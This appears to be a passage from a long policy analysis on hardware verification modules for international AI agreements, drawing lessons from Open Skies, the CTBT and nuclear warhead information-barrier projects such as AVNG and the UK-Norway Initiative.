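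For now, states can only negotiate access among themselves. The Biden administration invited China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom to send observers to the US test site in Nevada, but China and Russia declined. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) cites a September 2026 Wall Street Journal report that American officials had been holding quiet talks with China about its arsenal amid doubts that it was observing the test ban. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) cites a CNN report that the two countries had discussed visits to US national laboratories and equivalent Chinese facilities, an idea China had raised first.

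## Which treaty procedures could be reused for AI chip verification modules

An AI chip verification module would sit in or beside the AI chips in a host state's data centres and give other states evidence of what the chips were doing. Some versions could also block uses that an agreement forbids. The Open Skies and CTBT negotiators wrote rules for cameras and seismometers that engineers already knew how to build. The module is still mostly a proposal, so its designers have to invent the device and the procedures for trusting it at the same time.

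### What a module would observe and report

In *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed adding "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or FlexHEGs, to AI chips so that several states could verify an agreement without seeing one another's private data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the technical volume of a later series, describes two main components, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor is a small, separate computer that monitors the instructions and data entering and leaving the AI chip. For example, it could add up the calculations that many chips perform for one training run and report whether the total stayed below an agreed limit, or halt the run at the limit. The host keeps the module in its own building, so the enclosure has to disable the chip if someone tampers with it.

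An Oxford report from 2025 puts more hope in devices outside the chip, such as network equipment. A new mechanism inside the chip might need the help of companies like NVIDIA and Huawei, and it would take years for the new chips to make up much of the world's supply. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a scheme that would work as follows:

1. Equipment in the host's data centre calculates hashes of the code and data that pass through it. The inspecting state receives the hashes, and the host keeps the data.
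2. The host later sends the data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and secured together.
3. Computers there recalculate the hashes to check that the host has supplied the original data.
4. The computers run tests on the data, including secret tests from the inspecting state, and release only the results.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), avoids reliance on any one device by describing six largely independent layers of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors for physical quantities such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A host would have to deceive all six. Readings from CTBT stations are also checked against one another, but most of those stations are outside the suspected country, whereas the chip features, network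 taps and sensors would all be inside it.

### Designs, simulations and products in 2026

Published work contains designs, simulations and some commercial components, but no complete module that rival states have tested. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms by how close they were to use and found that treaties would depend most on the least mature ones. He graded counting calculations on the chip, which a FlexHEG would do, as "requires R&D", meaning that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If the firms started now, the mechanisms would become widespread between 2032 and 2034.

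Devices that fit onto existing chips could be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought engineers could design and test one kind of FlexHEG in less than two years and then retrofit it. Harack and colleagues suggest that some devices outside the chip might take only months of focused effort. Both estimates assume the work is funded.

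The most developed recent design is the Secure Gateway Device, which would record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have simulated it in software but not yet built it. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. The researchers expect specialised hardware to reach that speed, and estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

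| Device | What it observes | What other states receive | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG | Instructions and data entering and leaving an AI chip | Reports on the chip's use | Design |
| Secure Gateway Device | Traffic entering and leaving a data centre | Hashes | Design and software simulation |
| Power sensors | Electricity use | Readings to compare with the declared work | Methods of interpretation unfinished |
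| Confidential computing | Software running on the chip | Proof of which software ran | On sale |

Confidential computing is a security feature that companies already use to hide their data from whoever operates the machine. NVIDIA did not intend the version on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, which a host state could carry out without time pressure.

More hardware may follow. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* page announces a first hardware design profile for late 2026 and proof-of-concept systems after that.

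Many treaty proposals don't include verification modules. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only four include verification devices on or near the chips. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspection can often replace technology that isn't ready.

According to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), policymakers in Washington increasingly favour technology that reveals where exported AI chips are, because smugglers took an estimated 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025. Such a tracker needs to satisfy only the exporting government, but a treaty module would also have to satisfy the country being monitored. Officials there may find it harder to trust the module if they have already encountered the tracker.

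### Who supplies the device

Under the taxi option, an Open Skies host could supply the aircraft if its cameras met a minimum standard. The equivalent for AI chips would let each state build the modules for its own data centres if they passed an agreed test of how reliably they detect forbidden uses. That would remove the host's fear that foreign equipment could spy on it. The inspecting state would be worse off than under Open Skies, because a host-built module could pass the test and misreport later.

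Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest passing everything through two processors, one from each bloc. Both processors would follow the same specification, and the module would lock if their outputs differed. Each bloc could then rely on its own processor, although both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors. Aarne and Petrie think buyers could accept the extra cost if it raised the overhead from, say, 5 to 10 per cent.

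Aarne and Petrie also consider having each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips. This is closer to normal Open Skies practice, in which the inspecting state brings the aircraft. The supplier would have a strong incentive to make an enclosure that the host could not open. They would not extend this to the processor, because a supplier could use a deliberate flaw to restrict its rival's chips.

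In the gateway device, the inspecting state provides the processor that calculates the hashes, and the host provides the unit that controls when they leave the building. Passive components split the light in the optical fibres so that each side receives a copy of what the other's unit sends. Neither side has to trust the other's electronics, so this is better than the taxi option for the equipment it covers. But the device covers only the edge of the data centre, so it makes the results of a secret computation harder to smuggle out but doesn't directly prevent the computation.

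### A ceiling on what the module may learn

Negotiators could agree on a minimum interval between power readings, a close counterpart to the treaty's 30-centimetre limit for cameras. Harack and colleagues note that detailed readings of a computer's power use can sometimes reveal the data it is processing, whereas aggregated readings don't carry the same danger. Technicians from both sides could work out the right interval by experiment, much as Open Skies teams worked out Hmin from a striped target.

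A module that monitors calculations could be limited to sending a short list of permitted messages, such as a hash, a total or a yes-or-no answer. The host could enforce this limit by reading everything that leaves the module.

An agreement would have to limit how often the module reports and how long recipients keep the reports, as well as limiting each message. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that a series of harmless reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are, especially to an analyst who also had satellite images and hiring records. Future AI systems might extract still more from old reports, much as General Rand feared that Russia would later sharpen its Open Skies pictures.

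Daley wants the host to be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. The host can check what they collected by looking at its own end of the cable. Checking what they kept and disclosed would be much harder, just as Russia could not check whether the remaining Open Skies members were passing pictures of its territory to the United States.

### Parts that every member can obtain

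Open Skies sensors had to be commercially available to all members. A more useful rule for modules would be to require that every member can obtain the complete design. Aarne and Petrie consider existing commercial security chips a poor basis for a treaty, because manufacturers rush them to market and usually design them to resist attackers weaker than governments. They prefer designs from non-profit, open-source projects such as OpenTitan, and governments could fund further development of these designs.

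Members should be able to obtain the finished device too. An Open Skies member could ask another for film to test at home, but not for a camera. Aarne and Petrie would let security researchers take randomly selected modules and attack them, and Harack and colleagues propose cash prizes for anyone who finds a serious flaw.

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. A rule on verification modules need not conflict with these restrictions, because a module outside the AI chip doesn't necessarily require the most advanced manufacturing. A state could therefore share the module's design without selling its best chips to a rival.

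### Joint tests and a signed report

Joint certification could work for each type of module. Experts from rival states would run computing jobs of known size, check the module's count against that size and try to break into the enclosure. They would then sign a report containing the results, the design and the hash of the approved software. The inspecting state should choose some of the jobs and try to disguise them, because a host would benefit from a module that overlooked large training runs.

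The states would also need evidence that the modules in use match the type they tested. Aarne and Petrie would have someone other than the manufacturer test every guarantee processor, and would examine perhaps one finished device in 1,000 in great detail. If an attacker had rigged n devices, the chance of finding at least one in that sample would be:

1 − (1 − 1/1000)^n

The chance that the sample includes at least one rigged device is 63 per cent if there are 1,000 of them, but only 1 per cent if there are ten. Sampling would therefore pose a real risk to a state that needed thousands of rigged chips for a secret training run, but it would offer little protection against the theft of a powerful AI model, for which a single rigged device may be enough. Aarne and Petrie also propose distributing devices to customers at random, to make it harder for a buyer to obtain a whole rigged batch.

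### Retesting after changes

Under the Open Skies Treaty, owners had to give 90 days' notice of a new sensor, which would be unworkable for repairs in a data centre. Cankaya and colleagues estimate, using failure rates from Meta's training of Llama 3, that a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day.

The CTBT practice of requiring revalidation only for sufficiently important changes is more suitable. Replacing a broken module with a certified spare might require only a record of its seal and key, while a new type of module would need a full joint test. Harack and colleagues would bring inspectors back when the host wants to reconfigure its hardware, when the inspecting state issues a challenge, and at random. A state could still try to disguise tampering as routine repairs, as a CTBT host could, so the spares would also need protection before installation.

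### Signatures that the host can read

Public-key signatures would need the least change to be reused. The module would sign its reports and send them unencrypted, as a CTBT station does. Unlike a CTBT host, an AI company minds revealing the measurements, so the module would sign hashes of its records. The inspecting state would later choose some of those records for examination in the neutral data centre.

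Detecting misreported records requires few checks. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if the host had misreported one record in 1,000, examining 3,200 records at random would have a 96 per cent chance of revealing the misreporting, however many records there were in total.

As at a CTBT station, verification would depend on keeping the private key inside the device, and Harack and colleagues see serious open questions about the security of keys in current AI chips. They suggest sending the hardware a new challenge every few seconds that it can answer only with its key, so that the host would have little time to take the hardware apart unnoticed. However, AI chips break so often that a missed answer would prove little by itself. The inspecting state would not know whether the cause was a fault or deliberate interference, as when the Russian radionuclide stations stopped transmitting in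 2019.

### Who approves the updates

Both treaties have standing bodies that can change technical rules without renegotiating the treaty. Aarne and Petrie expect that an agreement on modules will also need such a body to set the standard design, oversee production and decide which chips count as relevant to AI.

Past practice favours an international secretariat if many states join. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) analysed 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. States inspected one another in 95 per cent of the bilateral cases, while institutions supplied the inspectors in 47 per cent of the multilateral ones. Institutions also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states did. These figures reflect what governments chose, not which choice worked better, and Open Skies is a multilateral treaty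 in which states inspect one another.

Frequent updates make the choice harder. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. The Open Skies sensor working group took more than five years to produce the rules for digital cameras, and the United States then took nine months to approve the first Russian one. If a module had a security flaw, a nine-month delay would give a host plenty of time to exploit it.

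A secretariat could approve a repair without waiting for every member. But few governments would let international officials approve updates to a module that can block computations. A bad update could shut down a country's AI companies or its military computers, whereas a bad update to a CTBT station can at worst spoil the station's data.

The best arrangement would probably use both methods. States would decide by consensus what a module may collect, report and block, and a secretariat would test and issue repairs that don't change those functions. Each state could read the new code and check its hash before installation. The secretariat would need experts good enough to recognise a dangerous repair, and they would be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3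 million for senior engineers at leading AI developers.

The agreement would also have to specify what happens when states can't agree on an update. If the old approval expires and the chips stop working, any state with a veto can switch off its rivals' computers by withholding approval. If the old software stays in use indefinitely, a host that has learned to exploit it can block the repair. Aarne and Petrie propose updates with limited lifetimes, extensions when states disagree, and a baseline set of rules to fall back on. They also consider replacing consensus with a supermajority. The OSCC had no comparable fallback when the dispute over Cyprus stopped it from making decisions for eighteen months.

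### Trials before a treaty

Daley recommends the CTBT's Group of Scientific Experts as a model for joint testing before a treaty, but warns that the group's work took two decades even with existing arms control institutions to build on. He proposes much shorter rounds of tests, in which government agencies, AI laboratories, chip makers and cloud companies would find out what candidate devices detect, what they leak and how quickly they give warning. The first rounds could be unofficial, or each country could run its own in parallel.

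Baker and colleagues also call for pilot programmes and for "red teams", groups of experts who try to defeat the equipment. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes subsidising chips with built-in governance modules in public services such as national health systems. Trials in hospitals could show whether the modules slow the chips down or break too often. They would reveal much less about whether the modules could withstand a government trying to defeat them, so states would still have to test one another's equipment by attacking it, much as Open Skies members examined one another's cameras.

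The same paper argues that adoption, not technical feasibility, is the main obstacle to governing AI through hardware. Ansari's ratings suggest this is too optimistic for treaties between rivals, where governments that want a tested module can't yet adopt one.

### What other authors take from these treaties

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses Open Skies as an example of cooperation that reduces uncertainty and the risk of unintended escalation. Bucknall and colleagues mention the treaty's standardised sensors, the inspection before each flight and the host's right to supply the aircraft, and they also cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. They conclude that research on AI verification may be particularly suitable for cooperation. They base this on the risks of sharing it, such as leaking secrets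 or advancing dangerous capabilities, so the earlier withdrawal of the United States and Russia from Open Skies does little to weaken their argument.

Harack and colleagues draw on American and Soviet teams that developed nuclear verification methods together, and on the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. Engineers started work on that treaty's verification equipment years before the two governments signed it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues take the CTBT network as a model for continuous monitoring, with on-site inspections as a backup. Ansari looks to international nuclear inspections for tamper protection. He argues that modules should reliably show signs of tampering, since making them tamper-proof is unrealistic.

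### The case that politics made the treaties work

Sceptics doubt that any of these procedures would have mattered without the end of the Cold War. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 arms control agreements and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026 without a successor. They conclude that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel highly vulnerable, and that the opportunity has passed.

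Daley's account of the 1963 test ban talks also supports the sceptics. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, not seismology, and the talks produced a treaty that didn't ban underground tests. Daley accepts that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

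Wan and colleagues are pessimistic, but they cite the 2008 ban on cluster munitions as grounds for hope. A group of willing states set a deadline, allowed voting so that no country had a veto, and gained 111 signatories. This is a weak precedent for AI chips because the United States, Russia and China did not sign, and the United States and China are the two leading AI powers.

Politics decided when the Open Skies Treaty and the CTBT became possible, but governments could act before the opportunity passed because seismologists had already run trials for the CTBT and the Open Skies safeguards had been proposed before the Moscow coup. If the United States and China decided tomorrow to monitor each other's AI chips, they would still have to build the verification module.

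## Why an AI chip module is harder to certify than a camera or a seismometer

Rival states would have to convince one another that a verification module worked as agreed and did nothing else. Open Skies members could check much of this for a camera by photographing a striped target, and analysts can compare a CTBT seismometer's recordings with those of nearby seismometers. Five differences make a module harder to certify, though each has at least a partial remedy.

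### Hidden functions

The most important property of an Open Skies camera is its sharpness, which the target measures directly. A programmable device can pass every test and give accurate results during calibration, but still give false ones in use. *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007), a joint paper from the Russian weapons laboratory VNIITF and Sandia, calls the cause a "hidden switch". The switch needs hardware or software that changes the result, and a secret way to turn it on.

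In a module, the trigger could be a particular string of 128 bits in the data that pass through it. The module would count calculations correctly until the string arrived, and then leave a training run out of the total. Testers who didn't know the string could find it only by luck, because there are 2^128 possible strings, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A thousand machines, each trying a trillion strings every second for a thousand years, would cover about one part in 10^13 of them.

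Inspectors could instead open the device and look for the switch. Kryukov and colleagues wanted to keep the software very short and expected complete documentation to expose any switch in it. Documentation does not rule out a switch in the hardware, because it doesn't show what the factory put into the silicon. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues write in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (2026) that current inspection techniques cannot confirm the absence of undeclared logic among millions of transistors at a scale of about 50 nanometres. Researchers have also shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of some transistors, without changing the visible layout. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its design files among the problems that still need research.

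Very simple electronics avoid much of this difficulty. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a warhead inspection device built around the 6502, a 1970s processor with about 4,200 transistors. Scientists can check every transistor, according to Princeton Engineering (2019). The chip's age also helps, because its designers had no reason to hide a switch for use in warhead inspections, which nobody had yet imagined.

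However, early versions of the 6502 ran at about a million cycles a second and handled eight bits at a time. Even if the chip could process a new byte in every cycle, it would be 12,500 times too slow for a 100-gigabit link at the edge of a data centre.

Kryukov and colleagues assumed that inspection would miss some switches, so they also tried to block the trigger. They proposed a shielded housing with detectors that would reset the processor and erase its memory if a suspicious signal got in. Shielding would do less for an AI module, because the host could write the secret string into its own training data, which the module has to examine.

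A better remedy is to make a hidden switch useless. In the designs that give each side its own processor, both processors can calculate a hash of the same data. Only one hash is correct, so a switch that changed it would cause a visible disagreement the first time anyone used it. For this narrow task, comparing hashes would be a better check than a test flight because it would run continuously. The comparison works only for functions with a single right answer that both sides can calculate, and it wouldn't stop a processor from leaking information through the timing of its messages. Kryukov and colleagues dealt with a similar leak by displaying every result after a fixed interval, since the time taken to process a measurement could hint at the composition of the plutonium.

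### Secret workloads

Members of each treaty can obtain its monitoring data and analyse them themselves, but AI developers cannot be as open. A rival that obtained a model's weights, the numbers set during training, could run the model, and the workloads of a military data centre might reveal the armed forces' plans.

Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work and that a treaty might have to cover some of it. On that assumption, they judge that states couldn't verify rules on data centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even then.

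In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. START I, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on strategic weapons, scored highest at 58.69, and Open Skies scored 36.47. The researchers attribute the highest scores largely to political symmetry, since Washington and Moscow had the same incentive and ability to demand inspections. For AI, they expect reporting requirements to be feasible but deep access to systems and training data to be much harder to obtain. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose and don't measure AI verification, so their view of AI is a judgement.

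The best reply is that inspectors don't have to see the data, because they can receive hashes and have selected records tested in a neutral data centre. A hash reveals almost nothing about a file whose contents nobody can guess, but a state with a stolen copy can calculate that copy's hash and learn whether the host is using the same file.

Secrecy still makes every other check harder. An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence policy, argues that the familiar problems of verification make one another worse in AI. Each additional assurance may expose something valuable, and each attempt to protect it leaves uncertainty that domestic opponents can use to demand more assurance. If inspectors asked to test ten times as many AI records, for example, ten times as much secret material would pass through the neutral data centre. Under Open Skies, an extra photograph exposed much less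 because the resolution limit already restricted the detail it could show.

### Millions of modules

Open Skies members tested one aircraft of each type, and the CTBT network will have only 337 facilities. If every AI chip had its own module, states would need to certify millions of modules.

Inspectors could check the modules by sampling. Suppose a host has secretly altered 1 per cent of its modules and inspectors pick 300 at random. The chance that all 300 are sound is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so the inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one altered module. That chance is almost the same whether the host has one million modules or ten million.

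Specialists in nuclear inspection have used the same percentage. Shea recalls in *The Trilateral Initiative* that American, Russian and international officials planning inspections of weapons plutonium assumed that diverting about 1 per cent of the monitored stock could signal a strategic change. They never formally adopted the figure but used it to decide how many items to sample.

For AI chips, a check that reliably detects tampering only when at least 1 per cent of modules have been altered may be too lax. Baker and colleagues focus on uses that involve thousands of chips for several months, and 1 per cent of a million chips is 10,000. If a host had altered 1,000 modules in a million, inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. If the host had altered only 100, they would need to examine about 30,000.

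Large numbers also give inspectors an advantage they lacked under Open Skies. Nobody could cut open the only certified aircraft of its type, but a country with a million modules can spare 300. However, the calculation assumes that inspectors recognise an altered module when they have one in front of them. If they sometimes fail to, the chance of detecting a 1 per cent alteration with 300 samples falls quickly:

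| Chance of recognising an altered module | Chance of detecting the alteration |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 0% | 0% |

Sampling reduces the number of modules to inspect, but inspectors must still be able to find hidden functions in the ones they select. Comparing modules with one another would not reveal a switch that the designer had put into all of them. Even a fairly drawn sample shows only the modules' condition on the day of the inspection, so the rest would need seals or tamper-proof enclosures afterwards.

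### Evidence from outside the module

If a CTBT host alters a seismic record, stations in other countries still have their own records of the same event, but a training run produces no waves that a neighbouring country can record. Harack and colleagues expect satellites and intelligence agencies to reveal a rival's AI activity in broad outline, such as its investment in chips and power supplies, but not the details of its computations. Most evidence of those details would have to come from inside the host's data centres.

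Power use shows roughly how hard the chips are working. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such readings can reliably distinguish forbidden work from permitted work when a government is trying to disguise it. They think this would be more feasible if the host gave inspectors temporary access to its code, so they could record what known workloads look like.

Restricting the network between chips could provide a firmer limit. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange corrections to its weights, while chips that answer users' questions need to send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. This would make it hard to train a large model across many groups, but it would not verify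 what else the chips were used for. New training methods that need less communication would also weaken the limit.

Recomputation is the closest equivalent to checking one seismic station against another. The host declares what its chips did, and inspectors rerun parts of the work to see whether they get the same results. They then add up the declared work and compare it with the data centre's capacity. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. If verified jobs account for 7 million, the remaining 200,000 are equivalent to fewer than 300 chips running all month.

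A host could defeat this method by running its declared jobs more efficiently than it admits. If it reported 7 million chip-hours for jobs that took 5 million, it would have 2 million left for secret work, equivalent to nearly 2,800 chips running for 30 days. Inspectors therefore need to know how fast each job could have run. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, along with detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun.

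Recomputation could be better than seismology in one respect. Experts argued about the cause of a faint signal from Lop Nur, whereas two runs of the same calculation should match exactly. In practice, AI chips can produce slightly different results because rounding errors depend on the order of operations, but Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this. The greater weakness is that a rerun can check only work the host has declared. Rerunning the work also requires computers that both sides trust with the host's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

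People could provide evidence that doesn't depend on the equipment. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff could offer some assurance with relatively little preparation. The amount of assurance would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were. A secret training run might need fewer accomplices than a secret weapons programme, and the host could choose them carefully.

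### Approval times and chip generations

Open Skies members took more than nine years, from February 2005 to June 2014, to write rules for digital cameras and approve the first one. NVIDIA announced its Hopper chips in March 2022 and the next generation, Blackwell, in March 2024. At that pace, it would announce four or five generations of chips during a procedure that long, and a module built into the chip might be obsolete before anyone approved it.

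Political disputes took up part of that time, so governments that considered AI urgent could move faster. But hurried inspectors would probably find fewer hidden functions.

The module also doesn't have to change as often as the AI chip. A device that reads an optical fibre or a power cable could work with several generations of chips, until the network became too fast for it. CTBT hosts replace seismometers under performance requirements that experts set in 1997, and states could write similar requirements for modules. An older design also has a security advantage, because more people have had time to look for its flaws. Keeping a module across chip generations works best for external devices and doesn't help much with monitoring functions inside the AI chips.

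### Yes-or-no answers about plutonium

Researchers who design nuclear warhead inspections face a problem much closer to that of the AI module. The host wants to prove that an object is a real warhead or contains weapons plutonium, but a full reading of the object's radiation could expose its design. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), a good method must accept real warheads, reject fakes and reveal no secrets. The paper reports that fear of leaks has kept such methods out of practical use for more than fifty years.

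The early idea was to put a filter between the radiation detector and the computer that analysed its data. According to Kryukov and colleagues, this failed because a weak filter let secrets through and a strong one removed so much information that the results became unreliable. Designers then moved the whole analysis behind a barrier, so that the computer could use all the data but would show the inspectors only a yes or no.

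The Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, developed such information barriers for inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The United States and Russia wanted to be able to place plutonium from dismantled weapons under permanent monitoring while its shape and composition were still secret. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, writes that the participants first looked for an instrument that could not detect anything secret, but found none and settled on information barriers.

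They also lowered their ambitions. Inspectors would check only whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount of it. They would not try to prove that the container held a warhead or part of one.

In 2002 the project's working group reported finding no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out such inspections. Russia and the United States had been close to a model agreement in November 2001, but the Bush and Putin administrations had less interest in the project than their predecessors. The two governments declared it a success and ended it, leaving each country to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA. When Shea wrote his account, neither country had done so.

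American specialists had also shown a system of this kind to a Russian delegation. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, the visitors chose a plutonium oxide sample for a second measurement and saw that the system shut down if someone tried to breach the barrier. They could then examine the equipment up close.

Such demonstrations did not convince everyone. In an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, Alex Glaser of Princeton recalls a Russian inspector who visited the United States in the early 2000s. The inspector said the test had proved only that the Americans had a green light connected to a battery. The story is second-hand, but the objection is fair, because a host that owns the weapon and builds the machine can make the light turn green whenever it likes.

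### A Russian machine for American observers

The best test of joint design between the United States and Russia was the AVNG, a plutonium measuring system that grew out of the Trilateral Initiative. According to *AVNG* (Smith and MacArthur, 2019), American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on the initial design, the United States paid for the final system, and the Russian weapons laboratory VNIIEF built it.

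The AVNG filled a shielded room. Its control panel had a pair of red and green lamps for each of three questions. *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG Measurement System*, by Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues, gives the thresholds as more than 2 kilograms of plutonium and less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239. The engineers first tried to build the electronics from individual components, but the system needed more than a hundred signal lines and proved unreliable. They switched to commercial modules, each with a clear function that an inspector could look up.

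The machine had an open mode, in which a screen showed the full measurements of unclassified plutonium, and a closed mode, in which only the lamps worked. If the machine had behaved differently in the two modes, observers could not have used the open mode to check the closed one. The designers therefore used one computer to make the measurements and another to control the display. The control computer had the mode setting, but the link between the two carried data only from the measuring computer to the control computer. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) explains that the measuring computer therefore could not get the mode setting from the control computer.

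VNIIEF demonstrated the system over three days in June 2009. The American observers watched by video from a conference room outside the secure area where the machine was, so they had to check that the video was genuine. They telephoned the operators and asked them to smile and wave at the camera. Each morning they handed over an object that the Russians could not have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's recording. They also chose which plutonium sample the operators measured next and asked for a calibration with an empty container. Russian specialists had certified the samples beforehand, and the Americans had checked the analysis of the measurements.

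Thron and colleagues, who included Russian members of the project, report that these steps made the observers more confident but not certain. Separating the two computers blocked one way to trigger a hidden switch, but the measuring computer still received the radiation data, and a switch could have responded to a pattern in the data.

Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, concluded that adversaries could design a measuring system together, though with a great deal of work. He attributed this to a narrowly defined problem and frequent contact between the technical teams, who met twice a year in the early stages and held monthly calls. But he thought the project took much too long. Experts had set out the design requirements by 2001, eight years before the demonstration. Staff left in the meantime, and the engineers had to wait for budgets and political decisions.

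### The UK-Norway Initiative

Britain and Norway began designing an information barrier together in 2007, the first time a country with nuclear weapons had done this kind of research with one that had none. Norway had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and Britain had promised not to help anyone acquire them, which restricted what they could discuss. According to the UK government, the team began with radioactive cobalt-60 instead of plutonium so that its members could talk freely.

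The device they built was light, battery-powered and made from commercial components. It measured gamma rays and reported whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above a threshold. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes how the team tested it on plutonium samples at Dounreay, Scotland, in autumn 2012, then improved its accuracy and tested the new analysis on standard samples in 2014.

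The team also wrote the software twice, to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. One version was in Ada, a programming language that is fairly easy to read but that another program must translate for the machine. The other was in assembly code, which is harder to read but much closer to what the processor does.

After eight years, the two governments still called the device a research tool and said several factors would make it difficult to use in real inspections. Part of the difficulty came from restrictions on the inspectors. In a 2010 exercise at a British nuclear weapons site, Norwegians played the inspectors. Their hosts would not give them building plans or explain how the weapon containers were made, so they couldn't judge whether the seals and the radiation detector would work, or whether the host could fake the measurement. Norway and Britain are allies and both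 wanted the project to succeed, so rivals would probably have found it harder.

### Why both sides were hard to assure at once

The barriers hid the readings that inspectors needed to check. A designer could have added a transmitter to drown out the faint radio signals that might leak secrets from the processor's electronics, but Kryukov and colleagues rejected this because nobody would trust a device that contained an unexplained transmitter. They chose shielding instead. Shielding works only while the housing is closed, and opening the housing during a measurement had to erase the data. Inspectors could therefore examine the processor only before or after it handled secrets.

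Custody of the equipment was just as awkward. Under New START, the last US-Russian treaty on strategic weapons, inspectors who used their own equipment had to send it to the host 30 days in advance, according to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*. The host could partly take it apart for up to eight hours with an inspector present, and then stored it between inspections. The equipment was simple enough for both sides to accept this arrangement. An instrument that could recognise a warhead would be more complicated, so the inspecting state would want stricter checks on what the host had done to it.

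The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that an American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011, in which participants acted as hosts and inspectors, showed that confidence was also easy to disrupt.

Luke doubted that researchers could make much progress on information barriers in general, because each barrier has to protect particular secrets in a particular kind of measurement. Norway and Britain likewise found that equipment designed without a specific treaty in mind might not be usable. This is awkward for people who want to develop AI modules before governments have agreed on any rules. The AVNG's designers knew they had to answer three questions about plutonium, but nobody has yet settled the equivalent questions about a training run. A module that counts calculations would be little use for a treaty that limited what AI models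 can do.

Some researchers now want to remove the digital chip from warhead inspections. *Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser 2018) describes methods that use physical effects instead of electronics in the critical parts of the measurement. Kowitt and colleagues built a circuit from about 500 common electrical parts, such as resistors and single transistors, that inspectors can X-ray, test or take apart.

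The circuit works with a beam of neutrons. Each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies, and slower neutrons reach the detector later, so the arrival times reveal which isotopes are in the beam's path. The new circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive in agreed periods and shows the total on a row of lights, whereas a digital instrument would record all the arrival times. Only 15 of the circuit's parts handle the raw signal. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam also stops inspectors from working out the warhead's design from the totals. In tests, the circuit distinguished highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a genuine weapon component, from depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake.

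Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still tamper with a part in the factory or during shipping. They also haven't dealt with the detector, the cables or the high-voltage supply, and they haven't worked out how states would certify the circuit.

### A chip that both Washington and Moscow could trust

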